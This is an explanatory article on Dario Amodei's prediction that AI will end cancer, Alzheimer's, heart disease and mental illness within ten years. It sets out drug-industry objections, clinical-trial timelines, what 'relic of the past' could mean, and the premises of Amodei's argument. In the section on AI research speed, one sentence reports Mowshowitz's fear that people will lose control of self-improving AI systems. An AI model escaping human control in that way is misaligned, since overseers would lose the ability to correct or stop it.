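# Expert and drug-industry doubts about Dario Amodei's prediction that AI will end cancer and Alzheimer's within ten years

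## The prediction, the replies and how a drug is developed

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. On 10 November 2026, in a video for prospective shareholders, he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than ten years. Doctors, scientists and heads of drug companies began to respond within hours. Several of them expect AI to do a great deal for medicine but do not believe these diseases will be gone that soon.

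The four conditions are very different. Heart disease and cancer are the leading causes of death, and doctors already have many treatments for both, including some cures. Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia, and no drug stops it. Mental illness ranges from depression to schizophrenia, and psychiatrists still diagnose these conditions by talking to the patient because no blood test or scan can confirm them.

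### The video and the founders' letter

The 42-minute video is part of a roadshow, the presentations in which a company pitches its shares before they first trade. On the same day, Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in all. Most of the video is about products, computing power and money, but one of its eleven chapters is named after the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb.

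Amodei spoke about disease for a few seconds. He named "cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, mental illness" and said that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) and TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* both give this wording. He also said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", in which people solve problems they have failed to solve for millennia. He added that the company that gets the risks right will be the one society trusts to build the benefits.

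Amodei attached the "if" to the age of miracles. His sentence about the four diseases is qualified only by "I think", and the sentence about risks comes straight after it in the clip that Reece (2026) transcribed that day in *Disease relics*. A charitable listener will apply the condition to the diseases too, since the whole pitch was about doing AI properly. But a listener who concluded that Amodei had unconditionally predicted the end of four diseases did not mishear him. Amodei also did not explain what "this" covers. Given the remark about risk, it is presumably the safety of AI, though it might also include how governments regulate medicine.

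Anthropic's seven co-founders had been more cautious in their letter to investors. It was published on 26 October with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company must file with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Turner (2026) quoted the letter's passages on biology the next morning in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*. The founders believe that AI will "profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine", and they list diseases that it could "potentially" end: cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. They also wrote, in a sentence that Anthropic displays on its web page for the offering, that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach" if people manage it well.

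That passage sets no deadline and doesn't mention mental illness. On camera two weeks later, Amodei added both, dropped infectious and genetic diseases, and changed "potentially" to "will". On 20 November, after the shares had begun trading, CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* returned to the written version, which is much easier to defend.

Amodei had made similar predictions before. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史*, 2026), he had spoken on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* of fitting a century's medical progress into five to ten years, and in an essay this September he repeated that AI might cure most major diseases in that time. The Korean reporter 박 (*앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것*, 2026) notes that in August Amodei wrote on social media that saying AI will cure cancer is closer to a cliché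 than an inspiration, and that most people find it deceptive. He thought the way for AI companies to win over sceptics was to cure cancer, so it was strange that he raised the subject again in the November video.

### Who answered, and what they were answering

Many people saw the prediction in a short clip on the social network X. One post of the clip, with more than two million views, had a caption saying that the four diseases "will be cured in less than 10 years". The caption doesn't quite match Amodei's claim, because he had not used the word "cured" and a disease can become rare without being cured. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research in California, replied to that post. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, replied to the journalist Meg Tirrell, who had quoted Amodei's own sentence and asked biologists what they thought of it. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to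 push back* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces both exchanges.

Some of the harshest quotes in the coverage predate the video. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, told the *Wall Street Journal* "That's complete BS". *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026) and *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* (Shrivastav) both present the remark as a reply to the November prediction. Leiden cannot have been replying to it, because the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 summarised the same *Journal* article on 5 November, five days before Anthropic released the video (*龙头药企高管集体为“AI治愈疾病”叙事降温*, 2026). According to that summary, Leiden and two other drug executives were playing down general talk of AI curing disease.

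According to Ramesh, Leiden called BS on the idea that AI could cure 90% of human diseases within seven years. That covers far more diseases than Amodei's four and allows less time. Someone could reject that idea and still think the November prediction possible, though nothing else Leiden said suggests he thinks so.

| Date | Who | Where, and in answer to what | Position | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
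| By 5 November | Jeff Leiden, executive chairman, Vertex Pharmaceuticals | *Wall Street Journal*; the claim of 90% of diseases in seven years | "Complete BS": Vertex tried about 50 AI companies and got no working drug | Ramesh |
| By 5 November | Pascal Soriot, chief executive, AstraZeneca | *Wall Street Journal*; talk of AI curing cancer | Premature, because diseases and biology are complicated | 东方财富网 |
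| By 5 November | George Yancopoulos, president and chief scientific officer, Regeneron | *Wall Street Journal*; the same talk | AI will not turn fifteen years into five | 东方财富网 |
| 10 November | Eric Topol, cardiologist, Scripps Research | X; the captioned clip | Impossible in ten years, though he is "very optimistic" about AI in health | Marcus |
| 11 November | Rich Law, one of the experts whom Marcus quotes | X; the captioned clip | Too little biological data exists, and a drug needs years in the clinic | Marcus |
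| 11 November | Dave Ricks, chairman and chief executive, Eli Lilly | X; Amodei's own sentence | "Not likely"; progress will probably be steady and incremental | Marcus |
| 11 November | Rod Wong, physician | X; Amodei's own sentence | Timelines will get much shorter, but nobody may skip certain steps | Marcus |
| 12 November | Nicolas Kirchuk, chief executive of a cancer-drug company | X; Amodei's own sentence | Very hard in a decade; turning advanced cancer into a chronic disease is realistic | Marcus |
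| 12 November (date of report) | Karl Lauterbach, former German health minister | Public statement; the video | Impossible for cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years | Constantin |

The tally of replies in this table is a poor guide to expert opinion. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, gathered five of the nine under a headline that calls Amodei's claims ludicrous, and he was not looking for people who agreed with Amodei. The reasons given in the replies are more useful, and the best ones come from people who don't object to AI. Wong calls himself an "AI bull", and Ricks rejected the prediction in the same post in which he wrote that he was excited about AI in his industry.

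*Business Insider* published more reactions on 11 November. TechSpot sums up the medical view as being that AI could play an important part against cancer and Alzheimer's, but that the length of trials rules out a complete cure for either within ten years. The biotech executive Rami Elghandour also objected to putting such a promise into a share pitch, which he said reeked "of desperation".

Apart from the insults, critics raised three objections. First, researchers understand too little of human biology to know what most of the drugs still needed should act on. Second, testing a treatment in people takes years because researchers have to wait to see what happens to the patients. Third, "cancer" and "mental illness" each cover many different diseases, so no single discovery could end either.

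Ricks made two of these objections in one post. He wrote that "the map of biology is still largely a blank page" and called randomised proof in humans "the long pole in the tent", an engineers' phrase for the part of a job that determines how long the whole job takes. Marcus himself makes the remaining objection, that cancer is more than one thing.

Answering one objection may not answer the others. If an AI system identified the right protein to attack in every cancer, companies would still have to test the resulting drugs on patients. Even if trials took only a month, they would not help against a disease that nobody knows how to attack. Judging the prediction therefore requires knowing the steps from a laboratory idea to a drug on sale, and how long each one takes.

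### From target to patient

The lengths below are rough averages for an ordinary drug. Single cases vary by years.

| Stage | What happens | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | Researchers look for a substance that acts on a chosen molecule in the body, then improve it | 3 to 5 years |
| Animal tests | They check for poisonous effects and estimate a safe first dose | About 1 year |
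| Phase 1 | A few dozen people take the drug, to test its safety | 1 to 1½ years |
| Phase 2 | Up to a few hundred patients take it, for first signs of benefit | 2 to 2½ years |
| Phase 3 | Hundreds or thousands of patients take part, for proof of benefit | 2½ to 3 years |
| Approval | Regulators examine the evidence | About 1 year |
| Supply | The company manufactures the drug, and health systems pay for it and prescribe it | Open-ended |

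The stages up to approval take ten and a half to fourteen years in total. Shrivastav gives ten to twelve years for the whole cycle, and Yancopoulos spoke of fifteen.

Work on a drug normally begins with a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, on which the drug will act. A good modern example from heart disease is a protein called PCSK9. In 2003 geneticists in France traced dangerously high cholesterol in certain families to mutations in the gene for this protein. Researchers in Texas soon found that people whose copy of the gene did not work had low cholesterol and very few heart attacks. The effects of having less of the protein could already be seen in people, so a drug that blocked it seemed very likely to work.

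Few targets come with evidence that good. For most diseases, researchers have a list of proteins that behave abnormally in patients but no sure way to tell which ones cause the disease. The search for a target also has no typical length, so the table starts after it. Ricks is largely referring to this search when he talks about a blank page.

Once they have a target, chemists test large collections of substances against it or design one to fit. They then modify the most promising ones repeatedly, because a substance that binds to the protein in a dish may dissolve poorly, break down in the liver or bind to many other proteins. The version that overcomes these problems becomes the candidate. Much of this work is done in the lab on real cells and tissues, though software does a growing share. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins,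 and knowing a target's shape gives chemists a better idea of what might fit it.

Animal tests come next, usually in a rodent and one other species. They identify many toxic compounds but are much worse at predicting whether a drug will work in people, because mice do not naturally get Alzheimer's disease and a tumour grafted into a mouse is a poor model of one that grew in a person over twenty years.

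If the regulator agrees, the company starts Phase 1, in which volunteers take small doses that rise step by step while doctors watch for harm. These volunteers are usually healthy, but for most cancer drugs they are patients. In Phase 2, patients with the disease take the drug, and the company gets its first real evidence of whether it chose the right target. The largest share of candidates fail in this phase. Only about one in ten candidates that enter Phase 1 is eventually approved, and the share is lower for cancer and Alzheimer's drugs.

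Phase 3 is nearly always a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get the drug and which get the comparison treatment, so that any difference between the groups at the end comes from the drug and not from who received it. The company has to fix the endpoint, the outcome used to judge the drug, in advance. The endpoint often takes a long time to occur. If it is death or memory loss, the trial must run until enough patients in the comparison group have died or declined for a difference to show, and more computing power does not shorten that wait. Regulators therefore sometimes accept a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

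They did so with PCSK9. The first two drugs against the protein were approved in the United States in 2015, twelve years after the French discovery, on the evidence that they lowered cholesterol. It was 2017 before a trial of more than 27,000 patients showed that one of them also prevented heart attacks and strokes. The drugs cost about $14,000 a year at the time, American insurers rejected many of the prescriptions, and for some time most of the people who might have benefited went without. The target was clear, the drugs worked, and the regulator approved them without waiting for proof that they prevented heart attacks. By ordinary standards this was a success, but heart disease is still the world's leading cause of death.

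How much time AI can save depends heavily on where in this sequence it is used, and public statements are often vague about this. In Ramesh's report, for example, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggests that AI could cut the ten years of *developing* a drug to months or even weeks, while in Shrivastav's he suggests that it could cut drug *discovery* from a decade to a few weeks. Discovery ends with the candidate drug. If AI reduced that stage to nothing, the process shown in the table would be three to five years shorter, and seven and a half to nine years would remain. Shrinking all of development to weeks would require doing away with trials as doctors now run them.

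The founders' letter could cause a similar confusion. According to Constantin, the founders wrote that Anthropic's work can cut the time for writing reports on clinical trials "from months to minutes". That is a real saving, and companies will pay for it, but these reports are written after the last patient's last visit, so the trial itself takes as long as before.

These phases can take less time, because companies sometimes run two together and regulators can move quickly when they want to. At the usual pace, though, Phase 1 to approval takes six and a half to eight years, so a drug would have to enter its first human trial by some time between late 2028 and mid-2030 to be approved by November 2036. In late October Anthropic reported partnerships with six organisations that develop medicines, and drug programmes of its own, some of them on rare childhood diseases such as forms of muscular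 dystrophy. Ramesh notes that, by the company's own description, most of this work is still preclinical, the stage before human trials.

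## What it would mean for a disease to be a relic of the past

Even if regulators approved a new drug by November 2036, the disease it treats would not immediately become a relic of the past. Amodei did not define the phrase in the video, so journalists interpreted it themselves. TechSpot used "eliminate" in its headline and Ramesh wrote "could help cure", while EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) took him to mean that the four diseases would no longer be so baffling to doctors. A doctor could easily believe that cancer will be less intractable in 2036 but not eliminated.

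### Five possible meanings

Eradication is the strictest meaning, and smallpox is the only human disease that has been eradicated. The last person to catch it naturally fell ill in Somalia in 1977, nearly two centuries after Edward Jenner's first vaccination. The virus infects only humans, so it died out once health workers had vaccinated the people around the last patients. Amodei's four diseases are different. A few cancers come from viruses, but most begin in a person's own cells, as heart disease does in their own arteries. Each new generation faces the risk again, so Amodei can hardly have meant eradication.

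Amodei may have meant a cure for most patients. In the early 1960s acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the most common childhood cancer, killed nearly every child who had it, and doctors now cure about nine in ten. He has a personal reason to think of progress this way. *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (Singh, 2026) recounts that on 19 November, before Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, he spoke about his father, who died of a disease that became about 95% curable a few years later. Still, children get leukaemia as often as they ever did, and the cure takes two to three years of chemotherapy, so parents who have just heard the diagnosis would not call it a relic.

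For cancer as a whole, "most patients" is also an easy standard to meet. According to American Cancer Society figures in *Cancer in the US*, a University of Texas Medical Branch broadcast, 70% of patients now live at least five years after diagnosis, up from 50% in the 1970s. If five-year survival counted as a cure, doctors would already be curing most cancer patients, yet cancer is the second leading cause of death in the United States. Five-year survival can also mislead. The blog Slate Star Codex explains the sceptics' case with an imaginary cancer that always kills after ten years. Finding it in the second year instead of the seventh would raise five-year survival from zero to 100% without extending anyone's life.

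Preventing most new cases fits the word "relic" better. In 2008 Britain began vaccinating teenage girls against HPV, the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer. Within 15 years the rate of that cancer among women in their twenties had fallen by 90%, according to Slashdot's *Cancer Death Rates Fall One-Third in US Since 1990s*, which summarises an analysis in the *Economist*. But even very good prevention can take decades to reach everyone at risk. Most women who were already adults in 2008 missed the vaccine, and about 3,000 women in Britain still develop cervical cancer each year.

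An essay from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health makes a stronger claim, that only prevention can substantially reduce new cases of a disease, or deaths from it, across a whole population. This is true by definition for new cases, but it goes too far for deaths, which treatment can also reduce. Doctors began treating HIV with combinations of drugs in 1996, and American deaths from AIDS more than halved between 1995 and 1997, mostly among people who already had the virus.

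A disease can kill far fewer people than it once did without being a relic of the past. The American death rate from heart disease has dropped by about two-thirds since 1970, but it is still the country's leading cause of death. Cancer specialists still consider a large fall in deaths a worthy goal. When President Biden relaunched the US "cancer moonshot" in 2022, he aimed to halve the cancer death rate in 25 years. The experts in Harvard Gazette's *Bringing the cancer fight back down to earth* (2022) thought this was possible. They were relieved that he had not promised to eliminate cancer, because unrealistic goals erode public trust in science.

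The weakest meaning is that a disease can be controlled as a long-term condition. Leiden's company, Vertex, makes drugs that do this for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that clogs the lungs. An American baby born with it around 2010 could expect to live to the late thirties. The figure is now above sixty, largely because of a drug combination that US regulators approved in 2019, which patients have to keep taking. Control also increases the number of patients, because they live longer. Fewer than 30 million people had HIV in 2000, and about 40 million have it now. Doctors and patients are right to celebrate the longer lives, but a disease is not a relic of the past while the number of people who have it is growing.

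The best clue to Amodei's own standard is his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he hoped that any mention of disease would one day sound to today's children "the way scurvy, smallpox, or bubonic plague sounds to us". Of these, only smallpox is gone. Doctors still see scurvy in people who eat almost no fruit or vegetables, and in most years at least a few hundred people catch plague. Both seem like diseases of the past because they are rare, and because vitamin C cures scurvy and antibiotics usually cure plague if given early.

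By that standard, eradication would more than satisfy the November wording, and so would preventing nearly all new cases and curing most of the rest. Curing nine patients in ten would not be enough if as many people as before still developed the disease. Reducing deaths or controlling the disease for life would not count.

### How Amodei's wording changed

In the essay, Amodei set a separate goal for each disease. For cancer, he wrote that "reductions of 95% or more in both mortality and incidence seem possible", though some rare and difficult cancers might persist. About two in five Americans get cancer in their lifetime. A 95% cut would lower that to about one in fifty, which most people would probably accept as making cancer a relic of the past.

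Cancer death rates would also have to fall much faster than they have recently. A 95% fall within ten years would require a decline of 26% a year. Amodei put the recent decline at about 2% a year, and Biden's goal required about 2.7%.

His other goals were more modest. He expected people to be able to prevent Alzheimer's disease but thought that existing damage "may be very difficult to reverse". He put heart disease in a catch-all group with diabetes and obesity, for which he predicted improved treatment. He wrote that most mental illness "can probably be cured", but noted that he was no expert in psychiatric disease and that conditions rooted in the structure of the brain might be harder. Two days after the video, EconoTimes pointed out that Amodei was now predicting the same outcome for all four diseases. The prediction changed most for heart disease, from improved treatment to becoming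 a relic of the past.

Amodei was still cautious a year after the essay. In a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*), he phrased his answer as a question, asking "could we get 10 times the rate of progress" and so fit the medical advances of the whole century into five or ten years (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*).

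In an August 2026 post, Amodei predicted that AI could help make most human diseases curable over the next five to ten years, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026). In a post that month, quoted by Transformer, he also conceded that AI companies had not yet delivered on their "big promises to benefit the world".

Amodei repeated the forecast on 23 September, after Claude had helped to find what may be a new mechanism for editing genes. Mion (2026) mentions both in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. According to Jiemian News' *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病* (2026), he said that curing most diseases in five to ten years sounds hard but could happen if researchers apply AI at every stage of their work.

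Seven weeks later, in the November video, Amodei said "will be" instead of "could happen". He had used "will" before, on a World Economic Forum podcast, where he said that AI "will help us cure cancer". But there he predicted only that AI would help people find a cure, and he gave no date. In the video he predicted the outcome itself and gave a deadline.

He softened his prediction again nine days later in his Nasdaq remarks, saying that sufficiently powerful AI working alongside people "could" compress a century of progress into a decade, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026). "At this point, all we have are early results", he said, adding that experiments and clinical trials would still take time, even if AI sped them up a great deal.

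| Date | Where | What Amodei expected | When the period starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | A separate goal for each disease, most of them hedged | When powerful AI exists | 2031 to 2036 if that happens in 2026, otherwise later |
| November 2025 | *60 Minutes* | Perhaps a century of medical progress | When AI can work with the best scientists | Five to ten years after that |
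| 23 September 2026 | Online comment | Curing most diseases is hard but possible | Apparently at once | September 2031 to September 2036 |
| 10 November 2026 | Roadshow video | Four diseases "will be relics of the past" | Apparently at once | Before 10 November 2036 |
| 19 November 2026 | Nasdaq remarks | A century of progress is possible | When AI is powerful enough | Ten years after that |

The video is therefore the exception. The sentence was probably not a slip of the tongue, because companies edit roadshow videos and their lawyers normally check them. Amodei had said "could" in September and had the chance to say it again in the video.

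### When the ten years begin

Amodei changed the start date of his prediction before he changed "could" to "will". In August and September he was already talking about the *next* five to ten years, if the news reports paraphrase him accurately. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the period began only when powerful AI arrived, his term for AI that outdoes leading experts in most fields and can work on its own in many copies. He wrote that it "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer.

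He also worked out the optimistic case, in which the advances he listed would happen 7 to 12 years after October 2024, between October 2031 and October 2036. The deadline in the video falls about a month after that range ends, so Amodei hasn't brought the date forward. Either he has dropped the condition, or he thinks powerful AI has more or less arrived.

Amodei's other statements leave it unclear when the five to ten years begin. Earlier in 2026, on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he thought that "a country of geniuses in a data center", his nickname for powerful AI, was still a few years away. If it came in 2029, the five to ten years would end between 2034 and 2039. On *60 Minutes*, however, he required only AI that can work with the best human scientists. Someone who thinks Claude already meets that lower standard could start counting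 now.

At the usual pace of trials and approval, the November 2036 deadline leaves researchers roughly two to three and a half years to find a drug and get it ready for testing in people. A November 2039 deadline would give them five to six and a half years.

The date matters even more for Alzheimer's disease. If doctors can prevent it but not reverse it, it will become rare only as the people who already have it die. Patients typically live four to eight years after diagnosis. For the disease to be a relic in 2036, new cases would have to almost stop by about 2030, and any preventive treatment would have to be in wide use before then.

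A prediction whose deadline depends on when powerful AI arrives is also very hard to disprove. If cancer is still common in 2037, Amodei could say that powerful AI only arrived in 2030, so the deadline is 2040. To his credit, he named a period that seems to start now, so people can check his prediction when it ends.

### Which meanings the critics reject

None of the critics quoted so far has explicitly rejected all five meanings. Lauterbach comes closest, but Constantin's report has him calling only *curing* cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years impossible. Topol was answering a caption that used the word "cured". Neither ruled out a sharp fall in deaths, and Topol's optimism about AI in health suggests he would welcome such a forecast.

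Some of the critics' reasons support broader conclusions than the ones they draw. A drug that controls a disease goes through the same phases of testing as one that cures it. If Rich Law and the drug executives in Shrivastav's article are right that AI cannot bypass the years of testing, their argument counts against any meaning of "relic of the past" that depends on a drug nobody has yet discovered, including long-term control. It doesn't apply to the vaccines, blood-pressure pills and help with quitting smoking that doctors can already offer, which could lower deaths a good deal by 2036.

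The steady progress Ricks expects could easily mean fewer deaths each year. Kirchuk would settle for less than a cure, and thinks doctors can realistically turn advanced cancer into a chronic condition. Doctors have done this for at least one cancer, chronic myeloid leukaemia. Since 2001, a daily pill called imatinib has given most people with the disease a nearly normal lifespan. If Kirchuk is right about other cancers, far fewer people will die of them, so the number living with them will rise sharply.

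Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm, said that AI may help people conquer cancer within the lifetime of the present generation, according to 凤凰网. His statement keeps Amodei's goal of defeating the disease but not the ten-year deadline.

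## The argument for a ten-year horizon

Amodei did not explain in the video why ten years should be enough. He had given his reasons two years earlier in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he called the result a "compressed 21st century". Amodei does not number his steps, but the argument has five premises:

1. Powerful AI will exist within a few years.
2. Much of the progress in medicine comes from a small number of broad discoveries, such as CRISPR, a technique for editing genes.
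3. A shortage of skilled insight held these discoveries back, and many could have come years sooner.
4. Millions of copies of a powerful AI could therefore make such discoveries at least ten times as often.
5. The remaining delays, physical and legal, can become short enough for the results to reach patients in time.

He concludes that if all five are true, people will make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years of powerful AI's arrival. He calls this a guess and warns that everything in the essay "could very easily be wrong".

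### Where more intelligence stops helping

Amodei rejects the idea that AI would transform the world within days, because building hardware and running experiments would still take time. He also rejects the opposite idea, that extra intelligence would add very little. For each scientific task, he wants to know what would limit progress once intelligence is plentiful, in the way that a lack of planes limits an air force however many pilots it hires.

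Amodei lists five things that might limit what even a very intelligent AI can achieve. Intelligence can't speed up some processes in the outside world, such as the growth of cells and animals. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead. People also impose limits, such as laws on clinical trials. Finally, nobody can break the laws of physics.

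Biologists run into most of these limits. Growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and studies in people take years or decades. Amodei, who once worked on measuring proteins, adds that biologists have a lot of data but little that cleanly isolates one effect from thousands of others.

Amodei replies that these limits loosen over time, because AI could help scientists invent better instruments, or cell models that replace some animal experiments. He also has in mind a "virtual biologist" that plans experiments, directs robots or human staff to carry them out, and invents new methods when the old ones fail. Sceptics, he argues, are picturing software that only analyses data and so cannot make up for bad data.

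### Will powerful AI arrive in time?

In the essay, Amodei assumed that powerful AI would come reasonably soon, so support for his first premise must come from elsewhere. He defined powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, can control laboratory equipment through a computer, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeated the definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

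The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research and interviewed about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this conclusion grim because he fears that people will lose control of such systems.

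Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

The bigger problem for medicine is that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Researchers can often score a new version of an AI model the same day they change it, but they may wait years to learn whether a change to an Alzheimer's drug helps. Amodei himself predicts in a footnote that AI will probably improve AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because things other than intelligence will limit the rest of science.

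Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found faster progress on three of the four measures it examined: a general index of ability, the length of tasks that AI can complete, and mathematics.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has changed its dates several times this year. Its first milestone is AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the forecasters moved his date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, made only small changes. The group published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on the day Anthropic released Amodei's video. All the authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed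 AI development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

An AI that could do virtually all tasks would more or less meet Amodei's definition, since those tasks must include most of a biologist's. But the forecasters changed their dates mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. That is presumably METR's estimate, so the forecast adds little independent evidence. The group was also predicting when the AI will exist, not when a patient will benefit.

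Two mathematical results from the autumn are better evidence that AI can make discoveries. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude.

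If all 10,000 agents worked without a break, they did a hundred years of work in under four days. This is very close to what Amodei expects many copies of an AI to do for biology. But most of the limits Amodei lists barely affect mathematics. The agents needed no cells, mice or patients, and a computer could check their proof.

Together, this evidence makes powerful AI by 2028 or 2029 a serious possibility, which was much harder to believe when Amodei wrote his essay. It shows very little about how fast such an AI could carry out laboratory research or clinical trials.

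### Could the great discoveries have come sooner?

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. Besides CRISPR, he names better microscopes, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack cancer.

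Amodei thinks a shortage of talent limited these discoveries. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also came years after they first became possible. The successful projects were often small and short of money, so huge budgets can't have been essential.

CRISPR is his main example of a late discovery, and it fits only partly. Amodei writes that the system, part of the immune defences of bacteria, had been known since the 1980s and that people took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. But in 1987 Japanese researchers had noticed only an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA, and they did not know what it was for. In 2005 several groups reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which they could see because other scientists had by then sequenced enough viruses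 to compare. Experiments on bacteria used in yoghurt confirmed the immune function in 2007, and in 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed how to make the system cut DNA at a chosen place. A cleverer scientist might have saved several of those 25 years, but could hardly have saved all of them.

The history of mRNA vaccines suggests that a lack of money can hold back good ideas. Katalin Karikó, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the research behind the vaccines, spent much of the 1990s failing to win grants, and her university demoted her. Amodei counts this kind of neglect in favour of his argument, since it shows that discoveries come later than they need to. But a million AI biologists with good ideas would also need funding for their experiments.

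Amodei's examples are also weak evidence because they are all successes, and a successful idea tends to look obvious afterwards. One would also have to count the equally clever ideas that failed in the lab to know whether ideas or experiments limit the speed of progress. If nearly all of them fail, having more ideas would mostly lengthen the wait for lab testing.

I would still expect this premise to be partly true.

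Biologists publish far more papers than anyone can read, and an AI that has read them all should find connections that people have missed. In September, Claude helped to find a possible gene-editing mechanism, which Mion describes as a molecular machine. It is the kind of general tool Amodei has in mind.

### Ten times the discoveries, and the wait that follows

The tenfold figure is a guess. Amodei reasons that many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so copies of an AI could pursue them all at once. He doubts that a hundredfold increase is possible, because some discoveries build on earlier ones and experiments need several rounds. According to Open Magazine, he said at the Nasdaq in November that scientists working on drug design and cancer genetics can already do research with Claude in a fraction of the time it took a few years ago. That claim doesn't establish whether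 they are making more discoveries.

Even if the guess of a tenfold speedup is right, it covers only how often discoveries happen, not how soon each one helps a patient. Suppose powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027 and biology immediately moves ten times as fast. That would leave about nine years until November 2036, and only discoveries made early enough to get through development and testing by then would count. Subtracting the years that development and testing take from nine, then multiplying by ten, gives the progress that would be in use by the deadline, measured in years at today's pace.

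| Delay from discovery to approved treatment | Where the figure comes from | Progress in use by November 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Amodei's estimate for a drug that works very well | 80 years' worth |
| 7 years | Roughly the usual time from Phase 1 to approval | 20 years' worth |
| 11 years | CRISPR, from the 2012 experiments to the first approved treatment in 2023 | None |

The calculation is crude and leaves out treatments already in development, but it shows that the compressed century depends at least as much on the delay as on the AI. With a seven-year delay, even an extremely productive AI would give patients two decades of progress by the deadline, which would be remarkable but well short of a century.

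Amodei bases his one-year delay on the claim that better drugs need shorter trials, and on the Covid vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. He also hopes that better cell and animal models will reduce the number of attempts in people. But the CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease took eleven years even though it works very well. Leiden's company, Vertex, was one of the two that developed it.

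### Would a century be enough?

A century of progress would end these diseases only if human scientists would have ended them within a century without AI. Amodei says relatively little to support that assumption.

For cancer he relies on the trend in death rates, which have fallen by about 2% a year, so he thinks people are on course to eliminate most cancer this century. If death rates kept falling at that rate, they would be down 64% after 50 years and 87% after 100. The 95% reduction that he considers possible would take almost 150 years. Compressing a century of progress at the current rate into a decade would therefore save a great many lives but fall short of 95%, unless progress also sped up for some other reason.

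No comparable trend exists for Alzheimer's disease. Amodei expects better measuring tools to reveal the cause, after which prevention might be fairly simple. For mental illness, he guesses that researchers would learn to cure or prevent most conditions within a hundred years even without AI. The tenfold speed-up doesn't support either guess, though both could be right.

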